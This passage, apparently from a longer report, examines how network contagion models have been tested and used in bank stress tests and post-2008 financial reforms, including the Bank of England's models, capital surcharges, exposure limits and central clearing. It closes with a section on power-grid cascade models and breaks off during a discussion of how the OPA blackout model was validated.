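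A large sample of banks can also cover just one crisis. Ramadiah, Fricke and Caccioli (2020), in *Backtesting macroprudential stress tests*, used balance sheets of 7,783 US banks from the end of 2007, of which 306 failed by mid-2011. The same collapse in property prices hit many of these banks, so they amount to far fewer than 7,783 independent trials.

Ramadiah and colleagues ran one of the few tests of a contagion model against real failures. They cut the value of one type of asset, let the model's banks sell in response, and checked whether the resulting price falls bankrupted the banks that later failed. Their score is the share of failures the model correctly flagged minus the share of survivors it wrongly flagged, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Averaged over shocks to all 13 types of non-cash asset, the model did little better than guessing. It did clearly better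 only when the shock hit construction loans or one class of commercial property loans, with best scores of 0.59 and 0.42.

Ramadiah and colleagues identified those two types of shock by comparing the network model's results with the actual failures, which a supervisor in 2007 could not have done. For these shocks, a simple statistical model using only each bank's size and leverage usually did worse than the network model, but one that also used each bank's mix of assets did better. They object that the richer statistical model fits this one crisis too closely and could not handle a different shock. That objection is fair, but they also used the same failures to choose their shocks.

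The failures did not reveal how banks behave either. With small shocks and large price falls, the best fit came from assuming that banks constantly sell assets to keep their leverage steady. With larger shocks, it came from assuming that they sell only once they have failed. Inferring banks' behaviour from the failures therefore requires first knowing the size of the shock and the effect of sales on prices.

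Even a score of 0.59 would mean many false alarms, because failures are rare. If the model caught 80% of failures and wrongly flagged 21% of survivors, it would flag about 245 failing banks and 1,570 healthy ones. A supervisor who already feared a fall in commercial property could use such a list to decide which banks to inspect first, but not which to close.

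## How have central banks used network models in stress tests?

Central banks have mostly used network models to monitor contagion, and have set banks' capital requirements by other means. The Bank of England took one such model from research into regular use on confidential data. The Bank's main stress test estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession. When it published a contagion result alongside that test in 2023, it reported only that the risk was low.

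### How the Bank of England's model works

In the Bank of England working paper *The decline of solvency contagion risk*, Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues (2017) studied the losses that arise when UK banks write down their claims on each other. Like DebtRank, their model includes mark-to-market losses before a default as well as losses after one. Creditors revalue their claims whenever a debtor's default probability changes.

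In simplified form, a creditor values a claim with face value $F$ at

$$F\,[1-p\,(1-R)]$$

where $p$ is the debtor's default probability and $R$ is the recovery rate. Suppose a loss raises the default probability of the hub in the five-bank star from 1% to 11%, and creditors expect to recover 40% after a default. Each small bank's claim of 10 on the hub falls in value from 9.94 to 9.34. The loss of 0.6 comes out of the small bank's buffer of 5, which makes that bank a little more likely to default and lowers the value of its own debts to its creditors.

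A post by Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, covers the seven lenders then in the Bank's annual stress test, including Barclays, HSBC and Lloyds. The researchers had better data than most earlier studies because they had the banks' actual exposures to each other and did not need to reconstruct the network from balance sheet totals. These exposures consist of loans, debt securities and derivatives. The later model by Covi and Škrinjarić leaves out derivatives.

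### Why the estimated losses fell

The researchers compared how much contagion an initial loss would have caused in different years. The estimated contagion losses fell so far between 2008 and 2015 that the working paper calls the remaining risk negligible. According to the blog post, almost all of the fall happened because the banks' total equity rose and their exposures to each other shrank.

These two changes reinforce each other. Suppose a debtor and its creditor each have a buffer of 10, the creditor has a claim of 20 on the debtor, and the debtor loses 2. Under DebtRank's linear rule with zero recovery, the creditor writes off 20% of the claim, or 4, which is 40% of its own buffer. If both buffers double and the claim halves, the same loss of 2 leads the creditor to write off 10% of 10, or 1, which is 5% of its buffer.

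The decline also depended on how equity and exposures were distributed among the banks. In 2009–10 and again in 2011–12, changes in equity pushed the estimated contagion losses up even though the banks' total equity was rising or roughly constant, because equity and exposures had shifted between banks in a harmful way. Suppose two banks each have equity of 10, and only the first owes money to other banks, 40 in total. If the first bank's equity falls to 5 and the second's rises to 17, total equity grows from 20 to 22. But a loss of 4 at the first bank now uses up 80% of its equity instead of 40%, and under the same linear rule its creditors write off 32 instead of 16.

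This is a good argument for monitoring the network, since a supervisor who watched only total equity would have got the direction of the change wrong in those years. But a supervisor might have noticed the problem without a full contagion model by comparing each bank's equity with what it owed other banks.

The overall decline is more credible than any particular loss figure. Larger buffers and smaller exposures reduce contagion in every model discussed so far, so the choice of model hardly affects the direction of such a large change. But "negligible" describes the estimated level of risk, which depends on the size of the initial loss and the assumed link between equity and default. No major UK bank failed in the years after 2008, so that estimate could not be checked against a real failure.

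### What the 2022/23 stress test reported

According to the blog post, regulators adopted the model to monitor this type of contagion as part of the annual stress test. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2023) reports one such test, which covered eight large banks and building societies in a scenario where UK output falls by 5%, unemployment reaches 8.5% and house prices fall by 31%. Their combined core capital fell from 14.2% of risk-weighted assets to 10.8%, which was still above the required 6.9%, known as the hurdle rate.

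The results discuss contagion in four short paragraphs near the end. The Bank of England applied its solvency contagion method to the UK network of interbank exposures, including exposures to and among banks outside the stress test. It found that the risk to the tested banks from solvency contagion was low and well below its peak in the financial crisis. It also warned that the model captures "only one, partial" source of amplification.

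The Bank was much more specific about other losses:

| Source of loss | Effect on the core capital ratio in the first year | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | −4.1 percentage points | £125 billion |
| Trading | −1.5 points | Not given in the summary of results |
| Misconduct costs | −0.2 points | £11.1 billion |
| Solvency contagion | "Low" | No figure |

The Bank further divided the loan losses into mortgages, consumer credit and several types of business lending. The table that breaks down the fall in the capital ratio has no line for contagion.

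The Bank gave no reason for withholding a contagion figure. Uncertainty alone cannot explain it, because the loan losses are uncertain too. Many of the banks' models drew on years without high inflation or sharply rising interest rates, so the Bank's staff used their own judgement, raising expected losses on mortgages by 15% and on unsecured loans by 30% to allow for the cost of living. Their adjustments to the banks' submissions lowered the combined capital ratio by about 0.8 percentage points. The Bank acknowledged considerable uncertainty about these estimates but still published them to one decimal place.

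"Low" may still have been precise enough to decide which banks passed. Barclays had one of the thinnest margins. Its capital ratio fell to 8.5%, against a hurdle rate of 6.8%. It had £344.5 billion of risk-weighted assets at the start of the test, so it would have failed only if contagion had cost it almost £6 billion more. If the model's estimate was far below that, a more exact number would not have changed the decision.

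That reasoning holds only for the channel in the model. The test assumed that banks would keep lending to creditworthy households and businesses, and it did not include an additional liquidity stress. It therefore largely left out funding withdrawals and fire sales, which produce the largest estimates in studies of real networks. Covi and Škrinjarić put fire-sale losses at £23 billion for seven UK banks in a one-in-a-hundred year. Losses of that size would lower the banks' combined capital ratio by about 1.2 percentage points, more than twice the effect of mortgage losses in the 2022/23 test. The comparison is rough because their scenario was different, but it shows that a low estimate for solvency contagion does not imply a low estimate for contagion as a whole.

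### Was the model used again in 2025?

The next test for which banks submitted their own projections came in 2025. The Bank of England published the results that December in its *Financial Stability Report*, with annexes for individual banks. In the test, the banks' combined core capital fell from 14.5% of risk-weighted assets to 11.0%, and bad loans cost them £112 billion over five years. Neither the chapter on the results nor the annexes mention the solvency contagion model or give a figure for contagion between banks, though the Bank may have run the model without reporting it.

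The 2025 results include estimates of how other uncertain assumptions would change the outcome. If house prices fell by a further 10 percentage points, mortgage losses would roughly double. If banks had to pass on another 10 percentage points of any rise in interest rates to sterling depositors, the combined capital ratio would change by about 0.15 percentage points. The Bank could publish similar estimates for contagion, for instance by showing how losses change with the assumed recovery rate. Readers could then judge whether "low" meant £100 million or £2 billion. A £2 billion loss is roughly a tenth of a percentage point on the combined ratio.

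Some links between institutions counted towards the 2025 capital results. The trading losses include losses from the assumed default of selected vulnerable counterparties, so a bank with a large claim on one of them loses capital in the test. These are first-round losses, and the published results don't include any further losses to the bank's own creditors.

The test also counts some actions as helpful that a network model might count as harmful. Banks proposed emergency measures, such as cuts to costs, lending and trading positions, which together raised the combined ratio by 0.8 points. The measures reduced HSBC's risk-weighted assets from $897 billion to $839 billion. The Bank considered each proposal individually and rejected any it did not find credible. A bank can protect itself by shrinking, but if several shrink at once, fire sales may undo some of the benefit, and the published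 figures do not show how much.

The Bank of England also now runs its main test every other year instead of every year. If it still runs the contagion model only alongside that test, it will notice harmful shifts in exposures later than it would have with annual tests.

### Other official models

Before the financial crisis, Austria's central bank was using a network model for monitoring and regular stress tests. Boss, Krenn and colleagues described the model, called the Systemic Risk Monitor, in 2006. It turned the approach of Elsinger, Lehar and Summer into software for quarterly use. That approach combines simulated shocks with the Eisenberg–Noe payment rule.

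The Bank of England's earlier model, RAMSI (Risk Assessment Model for Systemic Institutions), covered channels that its later solvency contagion model leaves out. A 2009 working paper by Aikman, Alessandri and colleagues describes a version that combined loan losses, banks' income, debts between banks, fire sales and the loss of funding. Lenders stopped funding a bank once a score based on its solvency, its funding and general confidence crossed a threshold. They used the model to illustrate how losses at a few banks could grow into a crisis for the whole system. RAMSI is harder to defend than the later model because including the extra channels meant choosing a funding threshold and a price response for which there was little evidence.

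In European Union stress tests, banks calculate their own losses in a common scenario, assuming that their balance sheets keep the same size and composition. Supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) start from each bank's losses when they set guidance on how much extra capital it should hold. The ECB's economists study contagion separately, using tools that cover the system as a whole. One set of these tools, called STAMP€, appeared in 2017 and includes models of contagion between banks. The ECB uses it to help assess risks to the system.

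In the United States, one kind of link between institutions directly affects capital requirements. The Federal Reserve introduced a "stress capital buffer" in 2020, which it bases largely on how far a bank's capital ratio falls in its stress test. Banks with large trading or custody businesses must also assume the default of the counterparty whose failure would cost them the most. The resulting loss can raise a bank's requirement. The calculation leaves out the effects on the bank's own creditors and on other banks that the same counterparty's failure would weaken and that might then fail. In 2024, the Federal Reserve separately explored the simultaneous failure of five large hedge funds, and stated that this exercise would not affect capital requirements.

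A direct exposure is a more defensible basis for a capital requirement than a simulated cascade. A supervisor can check what a bank would lose if a named counterparty failed, and only the recovery rate and the collateral need much judgement. Each later round of a cascade adds assumptions about behaviour, and a bank could reasonably object to holding more capital because of assumptions about how its competitors would react.

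### Asking firms what they would do

The Bank of England took a different approach to behaviour in its system-wide exploratory scenario. It launched the exercise in June 2023 and published the final report the following year (Bank of England, 2024). Around 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. They accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts, which are UK government bonds. The participating banks accounted for about 74% of banks' activity in gilt repo, the market for short-term loans secured on gilts.

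The scenario was a sudden geopolitical shock that hit global markets for ten business days and led to the default of a hedge fund outside the exercise. The Bank asked each firm how the shock would affect it and what it would do. The firms responded in two rounds, which let the Bank examine how their actions would affect each other. The Bank also spoke to about 20 other firms, such as rating agencies and pension consultants.

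The exercise found a serious mismatch in the repo market. Many funds and insurers expected to borrow more cash against their bonds, but the banks generally did not plan to lend more at the start of the shock, and in some cases might not have renewed existing loans. The banks had the capacity to lend and were willing to borrow from the central bank, but they wanted to limit their own risk and worried about whether borrowers would repay.

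A map of existing loans would not have shown that the plans of banks and funds conflicted. Suppose a fund has borrowed 80 from a bank and plans to borrow another 20 in a crisis. Supervisory data record the 80, but not whether the bank will lend the extra 20 or ask for the 80 back, because the bank has not yet decided. A modeler would have to invent a rule for that decision, while the Bank of England could ask both sides and compare their answers.

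Trouble can spread without anyone defaulting on a debt, as the corporate bond market showed. Many pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to increase their holdings of gilts. When the shock reduced these funds' buffers, they asked the pension schemes for more money. Some schemes raised it by selling sterling corporate bonds, which other firms were also selling for their own reasons. Banks were willing to buy only limited amounts, and other possible buyers were slow to arrive. The Bank concluded that the market could suddenly become illiquid, meaning that sellers would find buyers only at much lower prices.

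The gilt market coped better, partly because LDI funds held larger buffers than in 2022, when their forced selling disrupted the market. But further sales would soon have used up the banks' willingness to buy, and regulation did not require all of the buffers that had helped.

In its final report, the Bank says it collected plans instead of relying on a model because earlier system-wide exercises, which were mostly model-based, struggled to capture complex behaviour under stress. The Bank, which had developed several of these models itself, writes that such weaknesses "have limited their influence on surveillance and policy making".

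Asking firms what they would do has problems too. A firm that knows its regulator will read the answer has a reason to describe sensible behaviour, and firms may not follow a calmly made plan in a real panic. The exercise also covered only one scenario, and the Bank acknowledges that a different shock or different starting positions would have produced different outcomes. It didn't estimate the probability that the corporate bond market would seize up, or a loss that a regulator could turn into a capital requirement. The repo result is more persuasive than most because it doesn't depend on exact amounts. The banks' answers contradicted what their customers expected, and if the banks overstated how much they would help, the true mismatch would be larger.

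The Bank plans to improve its own models of the whole system and keep them realistic by continuing to talk to firms. Its next system-wide exercise covers private markets, such as private equity and private credit funds. In the 2025 stress test, the Bank estimated that UK banks could have £173 billion of exposures to these funds and to companies owned by them or similar investors, equivalent to about two-thirds of the banks' core capital. In earlier tests, it couldn't separate these exposures from the banks' other lending. It still has limited data on who has invested in the funds and what the funds own, so anyone building a contagion model of this market would have to guess many of the links.

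### Which results affected decisions?

Two committees use the results of the main UK stress test to help set capital buffers, one for the banking system and the other for individual banks. Contagion plays no visible part in these decisions. The 2022/23 results mention no decision that depended on the solvency contagion model, and no bank had to strengthen its capital after that test in any case. The table shows how each central bank used the network part of its work.

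| Exercise | Use of the network result |
|---|---|
| Systemic Risk Monitor | Informed monitoring |
| RAMSI, 2009 version | Illustrated a risk |
| Bank of England solvency contagion model | Informed monitoring |
| ECB contagion tools | Informed monitoring |
| Federal Reserve counterparty default | Counts towards a capital requirement, but covers only first-round losses |
| System-wide exploratory scenario | Informed monitoring and work on market reforms |

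A "low" result could still have influenced a decision by giving the Bank a reason not to add a buffer for contagion between banks. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because they don't know what the Bank would have done if the result had been high.

The exploratory scenario has the most visible connection to policy. The Bank was already preparing a facility to lend directly to eligible insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds if the gilt market broke down when the scenario's report appeared, and the repo finding strengthened the case for it. In September 2025, the Bank published a discussion paper on reforms to the gilt repo market, including greater use of clearing houses and minimum collateral requirements. Its *Financial Stability Report* that December cited the repo finding as one reason to worry about hedge funds, whose net borrowing in that market had reached almost £100 billion.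 The exercise was only one reason for the reforms, since the Bank had other evidence for these concerns, including the real market disruptions of 2020 and 2022.

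## Did stylised network results justify real financial reforms?

After the financial crisis, governments made the largest banks hold extra capital, capped how much one institution could lose on another, and moved many derivatives into clearing houses. Officials often defended these reforms by pointing to the links between institutions. In his 2009 speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England helped to popularise the idea that the financial network is both robust and fragile. The theory behind these arguments came from models of imaginary, mostly identical banks. Such models can show whether a change raises or lowers risk, but the answer can depend on the size of the shock and on what "more connected" means.

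### Four regions that share cash

In *Financial Contagion*, Allen and Gale (2000) modelled four regions whose banks hold deposits with each other. The number of depositors who need their money early varies by region, so banks that run short of cash can draw on their deposits in other regions. Banks also invest in long-term projects, which lose much of their value if sold early.

The arrangement fails when the whole system is short of cash. Every region then withdraws its deposits from the others to avoid selling projects, the withdrawals cancel out, and the region in trouble gets no help.

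The following figures fit their equations. Depositors in each region put in 100, and the banks keep 50 in cash and invest 50 in projects that return 75 at the end or 15 if sold early. Normally, half of all depositors need their money early. A region can then raise only about 5 from early sales before its patient depositors would do better to run. If 60% of region A's depositors want their money early, A fails. What happens next depends on who holds deposits with whom:

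| Pattern of deposits | Loss to each region with deposits in A | Regions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, 25 with one neighbour | At least 7 | 4 |
| Two pairs, 25 with the partner | At least 7 | 2 |
| Complete, 12.5 with each of the others | About 3.2 | 1 |

The complete network is safest here because it splits the loss into pieces that each region can absorb. But the ring and the pairs have the same number of links, so counting links does not show which of the two is safer. Allen and Gale also assumed that nobody expected the crisis, so the banks had no reason to prepare for it.

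### Crises that are rare but enormous

Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, simulated 1,000 banks with random links. Each bank has 20% of its assets in claims on other banks, spread evenly over its debtors, and a buffer of 4% of its assets. Creditors recover nothing from a failed bank, so a bank with four debtors loses 5% of its assets when one of them fails, and then fails itself. A bank with ten debtors loses only 2% and survives, but it would fail if three of its debtors did.

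Failures can spread widely if each vulnerable bank that fails has, on average, more than one vulnerable creditor. This is most likely when banks have a moderate number of links, because with very few links a failure reaches hardly any other banks, and with many links hardly any bank is vulnerable to a single failure.

Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 networks at each average number of links per bank, made one random bank fail in each network, and counted a crisis if more than 5% of banks failed. The probability of a crisis peaked at about 80% when banks averaged three or four links. At each average above eight, no more than five of the 1,000 trials led to a crisis, but every bank failed in those that did. They call this "robust-yet-fragile". A regulator who sees a connected system survive many shocks can't safely conclude that it will survive the next one of the same size.

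The benefit of extra links depends on assuming that total lending between banks stays the same, so that more links mean smaller loans. If lending grew faster than the number of links, which Gai and Kapadia consider implausible, more links would always increase the risk of contagion. They also suggest that real systems lie in the region where crises are rare but enormous, because contagious crises are infrequent in developed countries. That is weak evidence, since crises would also be infrequent if banks' claims on each other were too small to matter.

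### When a shock is too big to share

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that the safest network for small shocks can be among the most dangerous for large ones. Their banks have equal debts to each other and must pay outside creditors first. If one bank suffers a shock, the threshold between small and large is

$$\epsilon^* = n(a-v)$$

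where $n$ is the number of banks, $a$ is a bank's normal short-term income and $v$ is what it owes to outside creditors. The threshold is simply all the spare cash in the system.

In this example, ten banks each have spare cash of 1, so the threshold is 10, and their debts to each other are large. The table shows how many banks fail, including the one that suffers the shock.

| Network | Shock of 8 | Shock of 12 |
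|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes every other | 1 | 10 |
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |

In the complete network, a shock of 8 leaves the first bank 7 short, and each of the other nine loses about 0.8, which it can absorb. A shock of 12 leaves the first bank 11 short, and the others lose more than 1 each, so they fail too. Splitting the system in two would save five banks from the larger shock, but four more would fail under the smaller one.

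Several shocks at once have the same effect as one large shock. In the complete network, a loss of 6 at one bank would not harm the other banks, but if two banks lose 6 each, the total of 12 exceeds the spare cash.

Dividing the network also changes who bears the loss. After a shock of 12, outside creditors lose 2 in the complete network and 7 in the divided one, because fewer banks use up their spare cash to absorb the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues judge networks by how many banks default, since each default destroys a long-term project. A deposit insurer might prefer the complete network even though all ten banks fail in it.

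### The hump that disappeared

In the Bank of England working paper *Solvency distress contagion risk*, Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021) tested how such results change when the banks are realistic. They applied the Bank's solvency contagion model to networks of 100 banks with 2% to 50% of all possible links, and generated 500 networks for each pattern and density.

They started with banks that had the same total assets and capital. In networks with a well-connected core, like real banking systems, they made three core banks default. As they added links, contagion losses first rose and then fell, much as in Gai and Kapadia's model. In regular networks, where every bank has the same number of links, adding links made no difference after a shock to all banks at once, because each bank had more debtors in trouble but a smaller claim on each.

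In both tests, total lending stayed fixed. When Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson instead kept the size of each loan fixed, so that every new link added lending, contagion only increased. Adding links can therefore make a network safer or riskier, depending on whether banks divide their existing loans or make new ones.

They then gave the banks realistic capital and exposures, using 2013 reports from about 180 UK firms. The hump disappeared and contagion losses fell sharply. The most connected UK banks had much more capital relative to their claims on other banks than the core banks in the artificial networks. Only about 2% to 6% of possible links existed in the UK data, a range in which networks of identical banks had looked especially dangerous. Applying the simple result directly to the UK would therefore have overstated the danger.

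### Capital surcharges for the largest banks

In 2011, the Basel Committee set the international surcharge for systemically important banks at between 1% and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. It also created a 3.5% category, initially empty, to discourage banks from becoming even more important.

The Committee's score for deciding which banks must hold extra capital has five equally weighted parts: size, links to other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. Network reasoning directly accounts for about a fifth of the score. Even that part uses totals, such as how much a bank owes other financial institutions, rather than its position in the network of debts. The rest of the case for the requirement was based on the damage failures did in the crisis, the cost of bailouts, and the advantage banks gain when lenders expect the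 government to rescue them.

To help set the levels, regulators used a principle called "expected impact". The surcharge should make a large bank's failure so much less likely that its expected damage is no greater than that of an ordinary large bank:

$$p_G \times D_G = p_R \times D_R$$

Here $p$ is the probability of failure, $D$ is the damage, $G$ is the systemically important bank and $R$ is a reference bank. In its 2015 white paper *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, the Federal Reserve used US banks' past losses to estimate how capital affects the probability of failure. It based the damage on banks' scores rather than on a contagion model.

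The surcharge depends heavily on which bank the regulator picks as the reference. Suppose every extra 1.5 percentage points of capital halves a bank's chance of failing. A bank whose failure would do four times as much damage as the reference bank's then needs a surcharge of 3 points. If the regulator instead picks a reference bank whose failure would do half as much damage as the original one's, the surcharge rises to 4.5 points. US and international regulators applied the same principle and reached different answers. In 2015, the Federal Reserve estimated JPMorgan Chase's surcharge at 4.5%, while the bank's international category was 2.5%.

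The most serious objection is that a bank's score need not be proportional to the damage its failure would cause. A bank with twice the score might cause three times the damage, or hardly any more, and too few such banks have failed for anyone to know. Acemoglu and colleagues add that popular measures of a bank's importance in a network can identify the wrong banks when losses spread through unpaid debts. They propose a measure of the distance between two banks that accounts for every chain of debts linking them.

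Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson found that, with realistic UK banks, most simple network measures were useless for predicting contagion, but the number of a bank's creditors still gave some indication of the danger it posed. They also argue that their results support surcharges, because strong core banks stopped losses from spreading. However, their data come from 2013, before surcharges began to take effect in 2016. The study therefore supports having well-capitalised core banks, however they come to hold that capital, but it cannot show whether a surcharge should be 1% or 4.5%.

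### Limits on large exposures

The Basel Committee's 2014 standard caps a bank's exposure to any one borrower or connected group at 25% of its Tier 1 capital. The cap is 15% when both parties are among the most systemically important banks.

Much of the limit's appeal comes from simple arithmetic. In the five-bank star, each small bank's claim on the hub is twice its buffer of 5. A limit of 25% of the buffer would cap that claim at 1.25, so the hub's failure could not wipe out any small bank, even if the small banks recovered nothing. Ordinary bad loans can also ruin a bank that has lent too much to one borrower, so the case for a limit doesn't depend on network contagion.

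The crisis did add a network argument for reform. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform law, limits exposures between large financial firms. Acemoglu and colleagues cite this limit as an example of a policy meant to stop distress from spreading. Their own results support narrower claims, such as their proof that increasing all debts between banks by the same proportion never makes the system safer, whatever the pattern of links. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson found that halving banks' exposures to each other greatly reduced contagion.

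The 25% figure long predates these models. The Basel Committee recommended it in its 1991 guidance on large credit exposures, as a share of a broader measure of capital. The models are compatible with many other figures. In Gai and Kapadia's model, a single failure cannot topple a creditor whose claim on the failed bank is smaller than its buffer, so a 50% limit would also have prevented one failure from directly causing another. A 25% limit lets a bank survive the total loss of any three claims within the limit, which is a reasonable margin of safety but not a calculated optimum.

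The 15% limit has a more explicit basis. The Federal Reserve argued in a 2016 white paper that two very large banks are more likely to get into trouble together than a large bank and an ordinary borrower, so a claim between them should be smaller to carry the same risk. This argument relies on common shocks and does not require failures to pass along a chain.

Limits on single exposures can also lead a bank that reaches its limit with one borrower to lend to several others instead, which moves the network towards the complete pattern. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, that helps with small shocks but can hurt with large ones. Such limits also do not cap a bank's total exposure. A bank with eight claims on other banks, each worth 25% of its buffer, has twice its buffer at risk. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson therefore support limiting total exposures as well as individual ones. They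 decline to identify a critical ratio of capital to exposures, because it would depend on the initial shock and on how quickly each bank's default probability rises as it loses capital.

### Central clearing of derivatives

A clearing house, or central counterparty, stands between the two sides of a trade, so that each has a claim on the clearing house instead of on the other. In 2009, the G20 governments committed to central clearing for standardised derivatives that banks had traded directly with each other.

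Pirrong, an economist at the University of Houston, lists several beliefs behind the decision. One is that a clearing house reduces exposures because it can offset more trades against each other, which is a claim about networks. If A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 10, a clearing house can cancel all three debts. Another belief is that clearing houses would demand proper collateral. That argument applies even to a single pair of traders, and regulators could require collateral without a clearing house.

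The insurer AIG, the most prominent example of what could go wrong, had sold banks guarantees against losses on mortgages and other assets. Glasserman and Young consider its collapse the event of 2008 closest to a cascade of defaults, but AIG fell because its customers demanded more collateral as the guaranteed assets lost value. Central clearing would not have helped much. The finance professor Darrell Duffie explained to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2009) that most of AIG's contracts were not standard, so no clearing house would have accepted them. The separate collateral rules that regulators later introduced for derivatives outside clearing houses address AIG's case more directly.

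Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, used network reasoning to show that central clearing can create new exposures by separating debts that would otherwise cancel. Suppose bank A owes bank B 10 on interest-rate contracts and B owes A 10 on credit contracts. The two debts cancel, so neither bank has anything at risk. If only the credit contracts move to a clearing house, A still owes B 10, but B now owes the clearing house 10 and the clearing house owes A 10.

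Whether this loss outweighs the gain from offsetting trades among many dealers depends on the numbers of dealers and products. If $N$ identical dealers all trade $K$ types of product with each other, and their exposures are independent and normally distributed, clearing one type reduces the average exposure only if

$$K<\frac{N^2}{4(N-1)}$$

With 12 dealers, the limit is about 3.3. Clearing one type of product cuts average exposure by 8% if the dealers trade two types, but raises it by 3% if they trade five. Clearing all five in the same clearing house would cut it by about 70%. Duffie and Zhu also found that using separate clearing houses for different products always leads to larger exposures than using one for all.

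Their assumptions can be challenged. *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?* (Garratt and Zimmerman, 2015) notes that Cont and Kokholm had found the conclusion sensitive to the assumed distribution of exposures, and it replaces the identical dealers with more realistic networks. In large networks where a few dealers have most of the links, clearing one product always raised the average exposure, but it could also make exposures less variable. In networks with a distinct core of dealers, clearing reduced the average once the network was big enough. Supporters of clearing can also argue that collateral matters more than the size of the exposure it covers. But a clearing house also concentrates risk, because its failure would hit all its members.

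Janet Yellen, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, acknowledged in *Interconnectedness and Systemic Risk* (2013) that some of the derivatives reforms had been controversial. Later that year, economists convened by international regulators used a network model, among other methods, to estimate the net benefit of the derivatives reforms at 0.12% of GDP a year. The G20 had decided on the reforms four years earlier, so this estimate could not have been the reason for its decision.

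Larger buffers and smaller claims reduce contagion in all of these models, so regulators could choose surcharges and exposure limits knowing only the direction of the effect. They had to rely on past losses, convention and judgement to set the levels. With central clearing, the direction depends on how much the clearing house covers, so a regulator who knew only that offsetting debts reduces risk could have increased the average exposure by clearing one product out of five.

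## Do power-grid models reproduce real blackouts?

Power grids offer a better test of cascade models than banks do. Major banks fail so rarely that checking a predicted default rate could take centuries, whereas one North American utility recorded 10,942 line outages in 14 years (Dobson, 2018, *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*). Engineers also know the physical laws that govern a grid, and these stay the same during a crisis, while a bank can decide to stop lending. With these advantages, researchers have built models that reproduce how often blackouts of different sizes occur. The models are much worse at predicting which lines will fail, and the standard ones could not have represented the cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025.

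### What a map leaves out

The simplest models use only a map of the grid. Its nodes, which engineers call buses, are the points where lines meet power stations, substations or customers. Its links are the lines and transformers. Power-flow models also calculate how much power each link carries. Many use a simplification called the DC approximation:

$$f_{ij}=\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{X_{ij}}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the power flowing from node $i$ to node $j$, and $X_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, roughly how strongly it opposes alternating current. $\theta_i$ is the voltage angle at node $i$, which describes the timing of the alternating voltage there. The power entering each node must equal the power leaving it, and this condition determines all the flows.

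Suppose a power station sends 90 megawatts (MW) to a city. One line runs there directly, two others form a route through a junction, and all three have the same reactance. The route through the junction has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries 30 MW and the direct line carries 60 MW. Then the line from the junction to the city fails. Many map-based models pass a failed component's load to its neighbours. Splitting the failed line's 30 MW equally would put 75 MW on the direct line and 45 MW on the line to the junction. In a real grid, the line to the junction is now a dead end and carries no power, so the direct line carries all 90 MW. If the direct line's limit is 80 MW, the map-based model predicts that the city keeps its power, and the power-flow model predicts a blackout.

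Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard 300-bus test grid. They removed up to ten nodes at a time, chosen at random or by one of four rules, and measured the damage in three ways. Two of the measures used mainly the map of the grid's connections: the average distance between nodes, and connectivity loss, which is the average share of power stations that a node can no longer reach. The third was the size of the blackout in a power-flow simulation where overloaded lines disconnect.

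| Measure of damage | Most harmful nodes to remove |
|---|---|
| Average distance between nodes | Those on the most shortest paths |
| Connectivity loss | Those with the most links |
| Simulated blackout | Those carrying the most power |

Someone with money to protect ten substations would therefore choose them by a different rule depending on the measure used. Across all the simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.48, so connectivity loss accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts.

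Hines and colleagues also tested a 2009 claim by Wang and Rong, whose map-based model suggested that attacks on nodes carrying little power could cause disproportionately large failures. In the power-flow simulations, removing the ten nodes that carried the least power blacked out 5% of demand on average, compared with 20% for random nodes and 72% for those that carried the most. The two studies measured load differently, so the result doesn't strictly refute the claim, but it is a strong reason not to protect substations that carry little power first.

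By all three measures, though, well-chosen attacks did more harm than random failures, so the map can give the direction of some effects. The study compared one kind of model with another but did not check either against real blackouts.

### How OPA simulates a grid over decades

OPA is a power-flow model that researchers have compared with real blackouts in detail. Its name comes from the institutions that developed it, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (2019), describe how it works:

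1. Each day, demand varies a little and every line has a small chance of failing. The whole grid averages about one initial failure every nine days.
2. After a failure, the model recalculates how much each power station should produce so that no line exceeds its limit. This is called redispatch. The model cuts off customers only if it has to.
3. Each line that was overloaded during the recalculation fails with a fixed probability, $p_1$. Any new failure leads to another redispatch, and the cascade ends when no more lines fail. The demand left unserved is the size of the blackout.
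4. In the background, demand grows by about 2% a year. The lines involved in a blackout get 7% more capacity, and power stations expand a year after the grid's spare generating capacity falls below 20%.

The slow changes in step 4 distinguish OPA from most other cascade models. Growing demand pushes the grid towards its limits, and the upgrades after each blackout move it away from them. Carreras and colleagues think this feedback may explain why the model matches real statistics so well. Because the simulated grid keeps changing, OPA estimates how often blackouts would occur over many decades and cannot estimate next week's risk on today's grid.

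### What did the researchers fit, and what did OPA predict?

Carreras and colleagues tested OPA on the grid that serves western North America, using official records of blackout sizes and ten years of line outages from one utility, which they assumed was typical of the whole region. They compared the simulated and real distributions of blackout sizes and of the number of lines lost, as well as how strongly outages propagated at each stage of a cascade.

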